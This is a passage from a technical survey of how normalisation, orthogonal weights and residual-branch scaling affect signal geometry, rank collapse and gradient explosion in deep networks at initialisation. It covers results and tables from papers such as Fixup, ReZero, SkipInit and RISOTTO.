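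Daneshmand and colleagues also found that the distribution of the initial weights still matters in a network with batch normalisation. They drew weights uniformly between $0$ and $2/\sqrt d$ instead of the usual $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$, which kept the variance the same but made the mean positive. Activations then lost rank despite the normalisation, and two standard convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, could no longer fit the CIFAR-10 training images.

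A later result describes what the surviving directions look like. Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, proved that the examples in a batch become nearly perpendicular. The case of two examples explains why. In a wide linear layer, a neuron's values for two examples of equal norm and similarity $\rho$ are Gaussian numbers $u$ and $v$ with correlation $\rho$. Their sum has a variance proportional to $1+\rho$ and their difference a variance proportional to $1-\rho$. If $\rho$ is positive, the sum is usually larger, and it dominates most at the neurons with the largest values. Dividing by the root mean square shrinks exactly those neurons, so the difference gains weight. Averaging over neurons gives a new similarity of

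$$\rho'=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}.$$

| Layers | Similar pair | Less similar pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

For $n$ examples, the 2021 paper measures the distance from perpendicularity with the orthogonality gap

$$V(H)=\left\|\frac{H^TH}{\|H\|_F^2}-\frac{I}{n}\right\|_F,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is zero when the examples are perpendicular and equally long. The theorem states that

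$$\mathbb E\,V(H_{\ell+1})\le2\left(1-\tfrac23\alpha\right)^{\ell}+\frac{3n}{\alpha\sqrt d}.$$

The first term vanishes with depth, and the second shrinks as the width $d$ grows. The theorem covers fully connected layers with Gaussian weights, linear activations and no mean subtraction. It also assumes that the examples stay linearly independent in every layer, by a margin $\alpha$. The paper defines $\alpha$ as a lower bound on the smallest singular value of $H$, but the proof requires a lower bound on the square of that singular value, which can be at most $1/n$.

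With this correction the guarantee is weak, because $V$ never exceeds one and the second term is at least $3n^2/\sqrt d$. The bound is therefore uninformative for a batch of ten unless the width exceeds 90,000. Measured gaps were much smaller, falling exponentially over about 20 layers and then levelling off at a value that shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt d$.

Convolutions appear only in the experiments. In a random ReLU network with 30 convolutional layers of 100 channels, the gap for batches of eight CIFAR-10 images shrank and then stabilised with batch normalisation, but grew without it.

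### Centring, rescaling and ReLU

Standard batch normalisation does subtract the mean, which changes the final angle. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) analyses this version in fully connected networks of infinite width. With most common activation functions, every pair of examples in a batch approaches the same similarity. The centred examples add up to zero, so for a batch of $B$ examples this similarity must be $-1/(B-1)$. ReLU, whose dual activation is $\hat R$, then raises it to $\hat R\big(-1/(B-1)\big)$. The resulting angle is about 75 degrees for a batch of ten and 71 degrees for a very large one.

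In a large batch, each layer reduces the gap between a pair's similarity and the value all pairs approach to about 73% of its previous size, so less than 5% of the gap remains after ten layers. A deep ReLU network with normalisation therefore places all inputs at nearly the same angle from one another, whereas one without it maps them all to nearly the same direction. In both cases, the network loses the information about which inputs were originally similar.

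Centring alone does not keep the examples apart. Nachum and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation but kept the centring and ReLU. After enough layers, every batch they tried collapsed to one tight cluster and a single outlier in a perpendicular direction. If a neuron's value for the cluster is below the batch mean, ReLU sets the whole cluster to zero at that neuron and keeps the outlier, and further layers increase the difference.

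### Random errors that stop accumulating

Batch normalisation changes how much the random draw matters in deep networks. Without it, the inner products in a network of fixed width drift further from their infinite-width values as layers are added. Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2022), in *On Bridging the Gap between Mean Field and Finite Width*, showed that with mean-centred batch normalisation the error in the inner products of $n$ examples is, up to constants and a logarithm, at most

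$$e^{-\alpha\ell/2}+\frac{n}{\sqrt d}$$

at layer $\ell$. The second term does not grow with depth. The proof assumes that the distribution of the activations converges exponentially to a unique limit, at a rate $\alpha$. The authors conjecture that this is true but do not prove it.

In simulations of linear networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, the error grew exponentially without normalisation and stayed constant with normalisation. For a batch of $n = 10$ and a width of $d = 1{,}000$, the constant error was close to $2n/\sqrt d$, or about 0.6, compared with a norm of 3.2 for the whole matrix of inner products.

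The same theory also implies that two different batches passed through one network end up with nearly the same eigenvalues in their matrices of inner products, provided that each batch is linearly independent. The activation vectors still differ from one random draw to another.

### The isometry gap

Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2023), in *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings*, use a different measure of perpendicularity. Let $G$ be the Gram matrix of $n$ examples, which contains all their inner products, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be its eigenvalues. The isometry of $G$ is the geometric mean of the eigenvalues divided by their arithmetic mean, and the isometry gap is

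$$-\log\frac{(\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n)^{1/n}}{\frac1n(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_n)}.$$

The geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so the gap is never negative. The gap is zero only if all eigenvalues are equal, which requires perpendicular examples of equal length. It is infinite if the examples are linearly dependent.

For two unit vectors with a similarity of 0.5,

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

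has the eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Their geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.866$ and their arithmetic mean is 1, so the gap is $-\log0.866\approx0.14$. At a similarity of 0.99 the gap is 1.96.

Isometry in this sense describes a set of vectors, not a map that preserves distances. If a network maps two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to perpendicular unit vectors, it reduces their isometry gap to zero but multiplies the distance between them by ten.

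Joudaki and colleagues prove that scaling every vector to the same length never lowers the isometry. If the original lengths have mean $\bar a$ and variance $v$, the isometry rises by a factor of at least $1+v/\bar a^2$. The proof makes no assumption about the weights, so it also covers trained networks, but it does not cover subtracting the mean, which can reduce the isometry. For example, centring $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ gives $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$, which lie on one line.

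### Where layer normalisation has an effect

In a wide random network, layer normalisation makes the examples perpendicular only if the network has a nonlinear activation function and the normalisation follows it. Joudaki and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the isometry gap shrinks exponentially at sufficient depth, at a rate set by the activation function's isometry strength. Isometry strength is one plus the fraction of the function's output variance that is not linear in its input. It is 1 for a linear function, which gives no guaranteed decay, and 1.27 for ReLU, which means each layer leaves at most about 79% of the gap.

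For two examples and ReLU, the similarity after one layer is $(\hat R(\rho)-1/\pi)/(1-1/\pi)$, the same as for kernels whose weights sum to zero. This reduces an isometry gap from 0.14 to 0.10.

Layer normalisation placed before ReLU barely changes the angles between examples in such a network. The random weights already give each example values with a mean near zero, so centring changes little, and rescaling cannot change an angle. The next ReLU then reduces the angles between examples, as it would without normalisation.

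*Transforming Rank* confirms that centring matters in residual networks, where each block adds the output of a branch to its input. When normalisation follows the activation at the end of the branch, subtracting the mean keeps the rank high, with or without rescaling. With RMSNorm, a common variant that only rescales, the rank collapses as it does without normalisation.

These results are compatible with a theorem about transformers, the networks behind language models. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that layer normalisation with its usual initial settings leaves the rank of the activation matrix unchanged, apart from a special case. Exact rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small. For example, a matrix with singular values of 1 and one billionth has rank two, although its columns nearly lie on one line. Layer normalisation can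 enlarge the small singular value without changing the rank.

### Why gradients explode

The rescaling that separates similar inputs also enlarges gradients. Consider a wide ReLU network with batch normalisation and a large batch. Before ReLU, each neuron's values have variance one. Afterwards their mean square is $1/2$, and a fraction $1/\pi$ of this is common to all examples. The next batch normalisation subtracts the common part, which leaves a variance of $\frac12(1-\frac1\pi)\approx0.34$, and then rescales the result to variance one. This multiplies squared gradients by $1/0.34$ on the way back. The slopes of ReLU halve them, so each layer multiplies the squared norm of the gradient by

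$$\frac{1/2}{\frac12\left(1-\frac1\pi\right)}=\frac{\pi}{\pi-1}\approx1.467.$$

Over 50 layers, the norm grows by a factor of about 14,000. Changing the weight variance has no effect because the normalisation cancels it. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) reaches the same factor by a simpler argument and reports a measured rate of 0.381 per layer on a logarithmic scale, compared with the predicted $\log1.467\approx0.383$.

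The same factor appears for layer normalisation after ReLU. It is also the slope of the similarity formula at $\rho=1$, so the gap $1-\rho$ between two nearly identical inputs grows by 47% per layer. In mean-field terms, the normalised network is in the chaotic phase, with $\chi_1\approx1.467$.

For other activation functions and large batches, the factor is $\mathbb E[\phi'(z)^2]/\mathrm{Var}[\phi(z)]$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian. It is about 1.18 for the hyperbolic tangent. This ratio is at least one by the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, and it equals one only for linear functions.

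With a finite batch, even a linear batch-normalised network has exploding gradients. Yang and colleagues found that the gradient grows by a factor of $(B-2)/(B-3)$ per layer for batch size $B$, which is 1.14 for a batch of ten and 1.01 for a batch of 100. The standard deviation of a small batch varies from neuron to neuron, and neurons where it is small amplify the gradient more than the others reduce it. Yang and colleagues also showed that at initialisation batch normalisation pushes the singular values of each layer's Jacobian away from one, whereas Ioffe and Szegedy had suggested that it might bring them close to one.

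Their experiments used fully connected ReLU networks with 384 neurons per layer. On MNIST, networks deeper than about 50 layers could not be trained at any batch size, and the limit on CIFAR-10 was similar. Shallower networks trained despite their exploding gradients because the first step of training largely corrected the imbalance between layers. Batch normalisation makes a layer's output independent of the scale of its weights, so larger weights receive smaller gradients. The early layers had the largest gradients, so their weights grew the most and their next gradients were smaller. In the deepest networks this correction went too far, and the early layers then barely changed. VGG19, a convolutional network, also began with exploding gradients on CIFAR-100, but after ten passes through the data its gradients relative to the weights were about equal across layers.

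Making the activation functions closer to linear increased the trainable depth, and so did enlarging the small constant added to the variance to avoid division by zero. Once this constant was around one, far above the usual 0.00001, gradients stopped exploding and very deep networks became trainable.

### Orthogonal weights as a remedy

Yang and colleagues' theory assumes Gaussian weights. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (Meterez, Immer and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with random orthogonal matrices and sets the batch size equal to the width, which makes the activation matrix square. If the examples in the batch are perpendicular and equally long, this matrix is orthogonal up to a scale factor, and it remains so when multiplied by an orthogonal weight matrix. Its rows all have the same norm, so no neuron has an unusually small standard deviation and the normalisation amplifies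 nothing. Gaussian weights would make the norms unequal again at every layer.

A real batch does not start out perpendicular, but it approaches that state. Meterez and colleagues proved that the expected isometry gap $\phi_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ decreases exponentially towards zero:

$$\mathbb E\,\phi_{\ell+1}\le\phi_0\,e^{-\ell/k},\qquad k=C\,d^2(1+d\,\phi_0),$$

where $C$ is a constant. With Gaussian weights, by contrast, the batch stops at a distance from perpendicularity that depends on the width. The isometry gap limits how much each layer can amplify the gradient, and the sum of exponentially shrinking terms is finite. The expected logarithm of the gradient norm is therefore at most a constant times $d^5(\phi_0^3+1)$ at any depth.

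For a width of 100, $d^5$ is ten billion, so the theorem rules out unlimited growth with depth but gives no useful estimate of the gradient's size. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the first layer's gradient grew exponentially with the number of layers under Gaussian weights but stayed level under orthogonal ones. The theorem assumes linear activations and normalisation without centring, but adding centring made little difference in the experiments.

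The remedy fails when a batch contains repeated images. Two copies of an image stay identical in every layer, but even the smallest difference between them would grow until they were perpendicular, so the network is extremely sensitive there. Gradients exploded when Meterez and colleagues put duplicates in a batch. They argue that ordinary batches avoid the problem. Their results support this for batches of up to 128 images, where random CIFAR-10 batches had an average rank of 127.99, but batches of 256 had an average rank of only 221.

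Nonlinear activation functions keep the representations of a batch's samples from becoming exactly perpendicular, and the gradients explode again. Meterez and colleagues therefore replaced $\phi(z)$ with $\phi(\alpha_\ell z)$ for the hyperbolic tangent and the sine. The gain $\alpha_\ell$ shrinks with depth, which makes later layers closer to linear. They had found empirically that a layer's contribution to the logarithm of the gradient norm is proportional to a power of its gain, so they chose gains that make this contribution fall faster than $1/\ell$ and keep the total over all layers finite.

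With this adjustment, fully connected networks with 100 neurons per layer could be trained on CIFAR-10 at depths of up to 1,000 layers, and depth had little effect on training accuracy. They did much better than networks with linear activations, so the shrinking gains had not made them effectively linear. In the 1,000-layer networks, the weight matrices of the middle layers stayed almost orthogonal throughout training, although their gradients were not negligible and nothing in training enforced orthogonality.

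## Skip connections and near-isometric residual blocks

Meterez and colleagues' shrinking gains make the deeper layers of a network nearly linear. A skip connection offers another way to the same end, because it can bring a layer close to the identity while the activation function stays as it is. A residual block adds the output of a branch $F_l$, usually two or three layers, to its own input. With a multiplier $\beta$ on the branch,

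$$x^{l+1}=x^l+\beta F_l(x^l),\qquad J=(I+\beta F_L')\cdots(I+\beta F_1'),$$

where $F_l'$ is the Jacobian of the branch. A small $\beta$ keeps every factor near the identity.

The usual choice, $\beta=1$, does not make a residual block near-isometric. Under He's initialisation, the output of a branch has about the same expected squared norm as its input and is uncorrelated with it, so each block doubles the squared norm. Fifty blocks multiply it by about $10^{15}$. Dividing the output of every block by $\sqrt2$ stops this growth, but the branch still contributes as much to the output as the skip connection does.

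### Shrinking the branch as depth grows

Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way*, worked out how small the branch has to be. Their branch is a single fully connected layer, $\phi(Wx+b)$, whose weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/(LN)$ for $L$ blocks of width $N$. The factor $1/L$ is the important part. If $X/\sqrt L$ is the Jacobian of the branch, the block has the Jacobian $Y=I+X/\sqrt L$, and

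$$YY^T=I+\frac{X+X^T}{\sqrt L}+\frac{XX^T}{L}.$$

Let $c$ be $\sigma_w^2$ times the mean squared slope of the activation function, averaged over the layers. The squared singular values of one block have mean $1+c/L$ and variance of about $2c/L$. Over $L$ blocks, the means multiply to about $e^c$. Dividing each variance by its squared mean and summing gives about $2c$. Neither result depends on $L$, and the activation function affects them only through $c$.

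In the limit of large width and then large depth, the whole distribution of singular values depends on $c$ alone. It lies between $1/s$ and $s$, where

$$s^2=\left(1+c+\sqrt{c(2+c)}\right)e^{\sqrt{c(2+c)}}.$$

| $c$ | Smallest singular value | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 4.59 |
| 0.125 | 0.60 | 1.66 |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 1.05 |

Dividing He's weight variance by $L$ gives $c=1$ for ReLU. The spread of the singular values is then independent of depth, but the network is still far from isometric. Keeping every singular value within 10% of one requires a $c$ of about 0.0045. Gaussian and orthogonal weights give the same singular value distribution, because only the weight variance affects it at leading order in $1/L$. In a plain network, Gaussian weights rule out isometry whatever their scale.

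Tarnowski and colleagues tested the theorem on CIFAR-10, using residual networks with 10 and 20 blocks and seven activation functions, including ReLU, the hyperbolic tangent and the sigmoid. With $c=0.125$ throughout, the measured singular value distributions nearly coincided. The training curves were also more alike than with equal weight variances, except that the sigmoid networks learned much more slowly. They concluded that the singular values at initialisation do not fully determine training or generalisation.

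The theorem describes the bulk of the singular values and can miss a single outlier. This branch ends in a ReLU, so every block adds a vector of non-negative numbers, and these vectors add up without cancelling. At $c=1$ and without biases, the norm of a signal grows more than a hundredfold over 100 blocks. A ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(x)=J(x)\,x$, so at least one singular value of $J(x)$ must exceed 100. *Transforming Rank* examines this build-up in normalised networks and shows that a second weight matrix after the activation function prevents it, because that matrix turns the shared component of each block in a different random direction. Most convolutional residual networks have such a second layer.

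### Starting with the branch switched off

Batch normalisation automatically shrinks the residual branch's contribution relative to the skip path. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, point out that a normalised branch adds a variance of about one per block, so the signal on the skip path has a variance of about $\ell$ at block $\ell$. Normalisation at the start of the next branch divides by $\sqrt\ell$, and that branch contributes only $1/(\ell+1)$ of the variance of the block's output. The squared gradient therefore grows by a factor of about $1+k/\ell$ per block, for some constant $k$. Over the whole network, this growth is a power of the depth, whereas in a plain batch-normalised network it is exponential.

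To test this explanation, they removed the normalisation and put a single trainable multiplier $\alpha$ at the end of each branch, a scheme they call SkipInit. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for convolutional networks with $d$ residual blocks.

| Scheme | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| SkipInit, $\alpha=0$ | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
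| SkipInit, $\alpha=1/\sqrt d$ | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| SkipInit, $\alpha=1$ | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| Each block divided by $\sqrt2$ | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |

The last row shows that a stable forward norm is not enough. Networks without normalisation train at every depth when $\alpha$ is small, and De and Smith recommend initialising $\alpha$ at zero.

Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020) derived the same formula from dynamical isometry in *ReZero is All You Need*. At $\alpha=0$ every block is the identity, so all singular values of the stack are exactly one, whatever the branch contains. Their toy model has one neuron per layer and the same weight $w$ in every layer, so an input $x_0$ becomes $(1+\alpha w)^Lx_0$ after $L$ layers. With $\alpha=w=1$ and 100 layers, the output is about $10^{30}$ times the input, and only an exponentially small learning rate would be safe. At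 $\alpha=0$ the output equals the input, and its derivative is zero with respect to $w$ and $Lwx_0$ with respect to $\alpha$. The first training step therefore changes only $\alpha$, and $w$ starts to change at the second.

ReZero made it possible to fit the CIFAR-10 training images with a network of 10,000 fully connected layers. In convolutional networks, Bachlechner and colleagues kept batch normalisation and added ReZero's multiplier. With the multiplier, a 110-layer network reached 80% accuracy after 14 passes through the data instead of 23. Its final error fell from 6.24% to 5.93%, a difference within the reported uncertainty. The final error of a 56-layer network rose from 6.27% to 6.58%.

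*Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019) scales the weights so that one training step changes the network's output by the same amount at any depth. The branches all push the output in similar directions, so each of the $L$ branches can contribute only $1/L$ of the change. In a branch $a_2a_1x$ with two scalar weights and $a_2=0$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $a_2$ in proportion to $\eta a_1$, and therefore the output in proportion to $\eta a_1^2$. Making this change proportional to $1/L$ requires $a_1$ to scale as $L^{-1/2}$. For a branch with $m$ layers, the last initialised to zero, the other layers are scaled by $L^{-1/(2m-2)}$.

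| Scheme | Starts at zero | Scaled down | Trainable additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixup | Last layer of each branch, and the final classifier | Other branch layers, by $L^{-1/(2m-2)}$ | Scalar biases; one multiplier per branch, starting at 1 |
| SkipInit | Multiplier of each branch (or at most $1/\sqrt d$) | Nothing | The multiplier |
| ReZero | Multiplier of each branch | Nothing | The multiplier |

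Fixup initialises the classifier to zero, so the Jacobian of the whole network is zero and only the stack of residual blocks is isometric. No gradient reaches the blocks in the first training step. The last layer of each residual branch is first updated in the second step, and the layers before it in the third.

After one pass through CIFAR-10, Fixup matched batch normalisation at the same learning rate and at depths of up to 10,000 layers. Zhang and colleagues considered scaling the branch layers both necessary and sufficient for extreme depth. SkipInit leaves those layers at full size, and its results suggest that the scaling is unnecessary, at least up to 1,000 layers. On ImageNet, a 50-layer Fixup network had an error of 27.6%, compared with 23.6% for batch normalisation. Fixup's training error was lower, so the gap came from overfitting. Blending pairs of training images narrowed the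 gap, with errors of 24.0% for Fixup and 23.3% for batch normalisation.

### The cost of short paths

A network that starts close to the identity also starts close to a shallow network. Multiplying out the Jacobian gives one term for every choice of branches that a path can run through:

$$J=I+\beta\sum_iF_i'+\beta^2\sum_{i<j}F_j'F_i'+\cdots$$

Suppose the branches are independent and have a mean squared singular value of one. There are $\binom Lk$ paths through exactly $k$ branches, so with $\beta=1/\sqrt L$ their total squared size is about $1/k!$. The path that skips every branch then contributes 37% of the Jacobian's squared size, paths through one branch contribute another 37%, and paths through two or three branches contribute 25%. Longer paths contribute less than 2%, even in a network with 1,000 blocks. With $\beta=1$ and 100 blocks, the average path, weighted by squared size, runs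 through 50 branches.

*Transforming Rank* (2026) treats this as one side of a trade-off, with rank collapse on the other. It mainly measures the effective rank of the Jacobian divided by the width, which is one when all singular values are equal and approaches zero when a few dominate. Matrix products and activation functions in the branch reduce this ratio, but the skip connection lets the gradient bypass them. In a 48-block network with a skip connection only around every fourth block, the effective rank fell across each group of blocks and recovered at the skip.

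If each of the $M$ weight matrices in a branch has its standard size multiplied by $g$, the effective rank at initialisation depends only on

$$\beta\,g^M\sqrt L.$$

Choosing $\beta=1/\sqrt L$ therefore keeps the rank constant as depth grows, which agrees with Tarnowski and colleagues' scaling. The rank also depends on where the normalisation layer is placed. Normalising at the start of the branch lets the branch shrink relative to the skip path as $1/\sqrt\ell$, and the rank levels off. Normalising after the addition resets the skip path at every block, so the branch keeps its full relative strength and the rank goes to zero. Fully connected residual networks with normalisation at the start of the branch trained on CIFAR-10 at every depth and weight scale in the paper's grid. With normalisation after the addition, accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing where the effective rank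 had dropped to 1–2% of the width.

The evidence for the other side of the trade-off is less direct. *Transforming Rank* notes that many leading language models keep $\beta=1$, which may mean that stronger branches are useful. It also notes that removing a single deep layer from a trained model of this kind does little harm. On the other hand, deeper models beat wider ones on synthetic tasks that require several steps of reasoning. The paper's own training task, CIFAR-10, is too easy to show what a network loses when its layers barely build on one another. Layers that start this way could also come to build on their neighbours during training, and gradually on more distant layers.

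### RISOTTO

Gadhikar and Burkholz (2022), in *Dynamical Isometry for Residual Networks*, object that switching off the residual branch leaves the network with little variety in its initial features. Their scheme, RISOTTO, keeps the branch at full strength and makes the sum of the branch and the skip connection an orthogonal map. It uses mirrored weights, which carry the positive and negative parts of a signal $h$ separately.

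Some residual blocks have a trainable $1\times1$ convolution on the skip path. If the two layers of the branch apply orthogonal matrices $U_1$ and $U_2$ to $h$, RISOTTO draws another random orthogonal matrix $M$ and sets the skip matrix to $M-\alpha U_2U_1$. The block then computes

$$\alpha U_2U_1h+(M-\alpha U_2U_1)h=Mh,$$

which preserves all norms and inner products exactly, at any width. All the kernels are zero away from their spatial centre.

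If the skip path is a fixed identity, the branch has to make the correction instead. Its first layer copies the activations, and its second layer needs the channel matrix

$$\frac1\alpha\left[\begin{pmatrix}M&-M\\-M&M\end{pmatrix}-I\right],$$

so that adding the input leaves only the mirrored $M$. The definition in the paper mirrors the identity as well, and this does not give an isometry. For a signal with the single value 1, with $M=-1$ and $\alpha=1$, the block then produces $-2$ instead of $-1$.

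The table gives the mean test accuracy, in per cent, of three runs on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The last column gives the result for the better of two versions of He's initialisation.

| Data set and depth | Skip path | RISOTTO | Fixup | SkipInit | RISOTTO, batch norm. | He, batch norm. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | Trainable | 93.71 | 92.05 | 10.00 | 95.29 | 95.38 |
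| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | Identity | 92.10 | 93.36 | 92.57 | 94.93 | 94.99 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 layers | Trainable | 60.63 | 58.25 | 1.00 | 73.11 | 76.21 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 layers | Identity | 56.17 | 59.26 | 42.40 | 78.45 | 77.40 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 50 layers | Trainable | 49.51 | 48.07 | 26.42 | 59.47 | 53.91 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 50 layers | Identity | 47.02 | 47.89 | 31.57 | 58.73 | 55.05 |

Without batch normalisation, RISOTTO beat Fixup in all three networks with trainable skip paths and lost to it in all three with identity skips. If the code followed the printed definition, the identity networks were not isometric at initialisation, which could explain the losses. SkipInit's failures with trainable skips are weak evidence against it, because De and Smith designed it for identity skips.

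Batch normalisation improved every RISOTTO network, by more than 20 percentage points in one case, so exact isometry at initialisation did not replace it. With batch normalisation, RISOTTO clearly beat He's initialisation on Tiny ImageNet, but results on the other two data sets were mixed. Like other networks with mirrored weights, a RISOTTO network starts out linear.

### A block that reflects

The other construction is nonlinear from the start. Its block is

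$$F(x)=x-2B^T\mathrm{ReLU}(Bx+b),$$

where the rows of $B$ are orthonormal, so that $BB^T=I$. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with a one for each active neuron and a zero for each inactive one. Except where an entry of $Bx+b$ is exactly zero, the block has the Jacobian $J=I-2B^TDB$, which is symmetric. Since $D^2=D$,

$$J^TJ=I-4B^TDB+4B^TD(BB^T)DB=I-4B^TDB+4B^TDB=I.$$

The Jacobian is therefore orthogonal at almost every input, even though ReLU sets half the values inside the branch to zero. Each active neuron reflects the signal across the hyperplane where that neuron switches on.

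Points on the far side of the hyperplane stay where they are, so the block folds the space. If $B$ is square and $b=0$, then $BF(x)=Bx-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Bx)=-|Bx|$. This is the absolute-value layer again, with a rotation before and after it, so a deep stack of these blocks with independent matrices makes all inputs alike. If $B$ has fewer rows, the block folds fewer directions and leaves the rest of the signal unchanged.

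*Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (Massucco, Murari and Schönlieb, 2025) considers layers of the form $\ell x+dA^T\sigma(Bx+b)$ with square orthogonal $A$ and $B$, and finds every case in which the Jacobian is orthogonal almost everywhere. In each case, the layer amounts to a function whose slopes are all $1$ or $-1$, applied to every coordinate after a rotation. If this function is continuous and has both slopes, it must take some values more than once. A continuous layer of this kind is therefore either linear, up to a constant shift, or a fold, which maps different inputs to the same output.

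### Persistent subspaces

The same paper tests such blocks on MNIST, in fully connected networks of width 64. A plain block computes $A^T\mathrm{ReLU}(Bx+b)$, and a residual block adds $x$. The reflecting block is the residual one with $A=-2B$. In the networks with shared weights, $A$ and $B$ are the same orthogonal matrix $Q$ in every block. The table gives the mean test accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

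| Blocks | Plain, He | Plain, independent orthogonal | Plain, shared orthogonal | Residual, independent orthogonal | Residual, reflecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.35 | 96.37 | 96.72 | 97.01 | 96.97 |
| 20 | 90.06 | 94.41 | 97.09 | 95.35 | 96.72 |
| 50 | 12.00 | 91.49 | 97.22 | 77.00 | 96.23 |
| 100 | 10.17 | 11.35 | 97.19 | 24.46 | 93.45 |
| 200 | 10.01 | 11.35 | 97.20 | 11.29 | 83.63 |

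The reflecting network lost 13 percentage points between 5 and 200 blocks despite its perfect initial Jacobian, as one would expect if folding makes the inputs alike. The shared orthogonal network lost nothing, although the ReLU in its first block deletes about half the directions.

Massucco and colleagues explain this with a condition weaker than dynamical isometry. A network has persistent subspace orthogonality if, at almost every input in the region of interest, there is a subspace of vectors whose length every layer preserves in turn. A shared matrix provides one because every layer preserves the same subspace. With independent orthogonal matrices, each layer preserves about 32 of the 64 dimensions, but two random 32-dimensional subspaces usually have only the zero vector in common.

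The shared network has a simpler description too. Since $QQ^T=I$ and a second ReLU has no effect on non-negative numbers, two blocks compute

$$Q^T\mathrm{ReLU}\big(QQ^T\mathrm{ReLU}(Qx)\big)=Q^T\mathrm{ReLU}(Qx),$$

the same as one. At initialisation the 200-block network is a one-block network, and it contracts angles only once. It avoids the problems of depth by starting shallow, as SkipInit and ReZero do, but without a skip connection.

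These results do not show that a persistent subspace is necessary, because the failed networks also had the wrong scale, which a fair comparison would have corrected first. Independent orthogonal matrices without He's factor of two halve the squared norm in every plain block, or increase it by half if the block has a skip connection. Two matrices with He's variance and only one ReLU between them double the squared norm. Over 100 blocks, each of these errors changes it by a factor of at least $10^{17}$.

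Very little isometry can be enough to start training. In 100-layer networks of width 64 with absolute-value activations, Massucco and colleagues made the initial weights orthogonal on some coordinates and zero on the rest. The networks trained reliably even when the weights were nonzero on only one coordinate. All weights were trainable, so training could restore the missing directions.

The convolutional tests are small. On Fashion-MNIST, a reflecting network reached 87.2% accuracy with 10 layers, 88.8% with 50 and 88.2% with 200, without the decline seen on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, plain networks with shared orthogonal kernels trained more easily than networks with He initialisation at depths of 5 and 50 and at all three learning rates tried.

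## Training very deep convolutional networks from a near-isometric start

By 2018, the best convolutional networks had hundreds of layers, and all relied on skip connections or normalisation layers. It was unclear whether these components improved the finished network or merely made it trainable. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* addresses the question by training networks that have neither component and start from near-isometric weights.

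### Ten thousand plain layers

Each test network first applies three convolutions that shrink the image to a grid of 7 by 7 positions for MNIST or 8 by 8 for CIFAR-10. It then applies a stack of up to 10,000 layers with $3\times3$ kernels and hyperbolic-tangent activations, averages over all positions, and passes the result to a linear classifier. Stacks deeper than 256 layers have 128 channels, so the deepest contains about 1.5 billion weights. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues left out the usual training aids, including a falling learning rate, to make the effect of the initial weights as clear as possible.

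One experiment compares two critical 4,000-layer networks trained on MNIST, one with Gaussian weights and one with orthogonal kernels of the same variance. The Gaussian network was still below 60% accuracy on both training and test images after 90,000 steps, or about 60 passes through the data. The orthogonal network exceeded 60% on test images after one pass and reached 95% after about seven.

Both networks are critical, so criticality cannot explain the difference. The spread of the singular values can explain it, but so can the drift of norms under Gaussian weights, because the network has 31 times as many layers as channels.

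Networks with delta-orthogonal kernels trained successfully on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 at depths of 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 layers. The number of passes needed to learn did not depend on depth, whereas the number of steps grew as $\sqrt L$ in Pennington and colleagues' fully connected networks. At 10,000 layers, test accuracy was 99% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. A 2,048-layer network with orthogonal kernels spread over all nine positions reached only about 70% on CIFAR-10. Both kinds of kernel preserve norms, apart from effects at the edge of the image, so the 12-point gap probably comes from the blurring that spread-out kernels cause.

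The extra depth did not improve accuracy. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues shrank the images early in the network to keep the computation manageable, and their best CIFAR-10 result with this design was 82% at any depth. A network of only 50 layers that kept the full image size reached 89.90%, about the same as the best result they could find for any hyperbolic-tangent network, 89.82%. Accuracy stopped rising somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues concluded that skip connections and batch normalisation probably improve the functions a network can learn, as well as making it easier to train.

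### Why orthogonal weights speed up a linear network

*Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) proves that the benefit of an orthogonal start can last throughout training in networks without activation functions. The network studied computes $f(x)=\alpha W_L\cdots W_1x$, where $\alpha$ sets the scale of the output, and gradient descent minimises its squared error.

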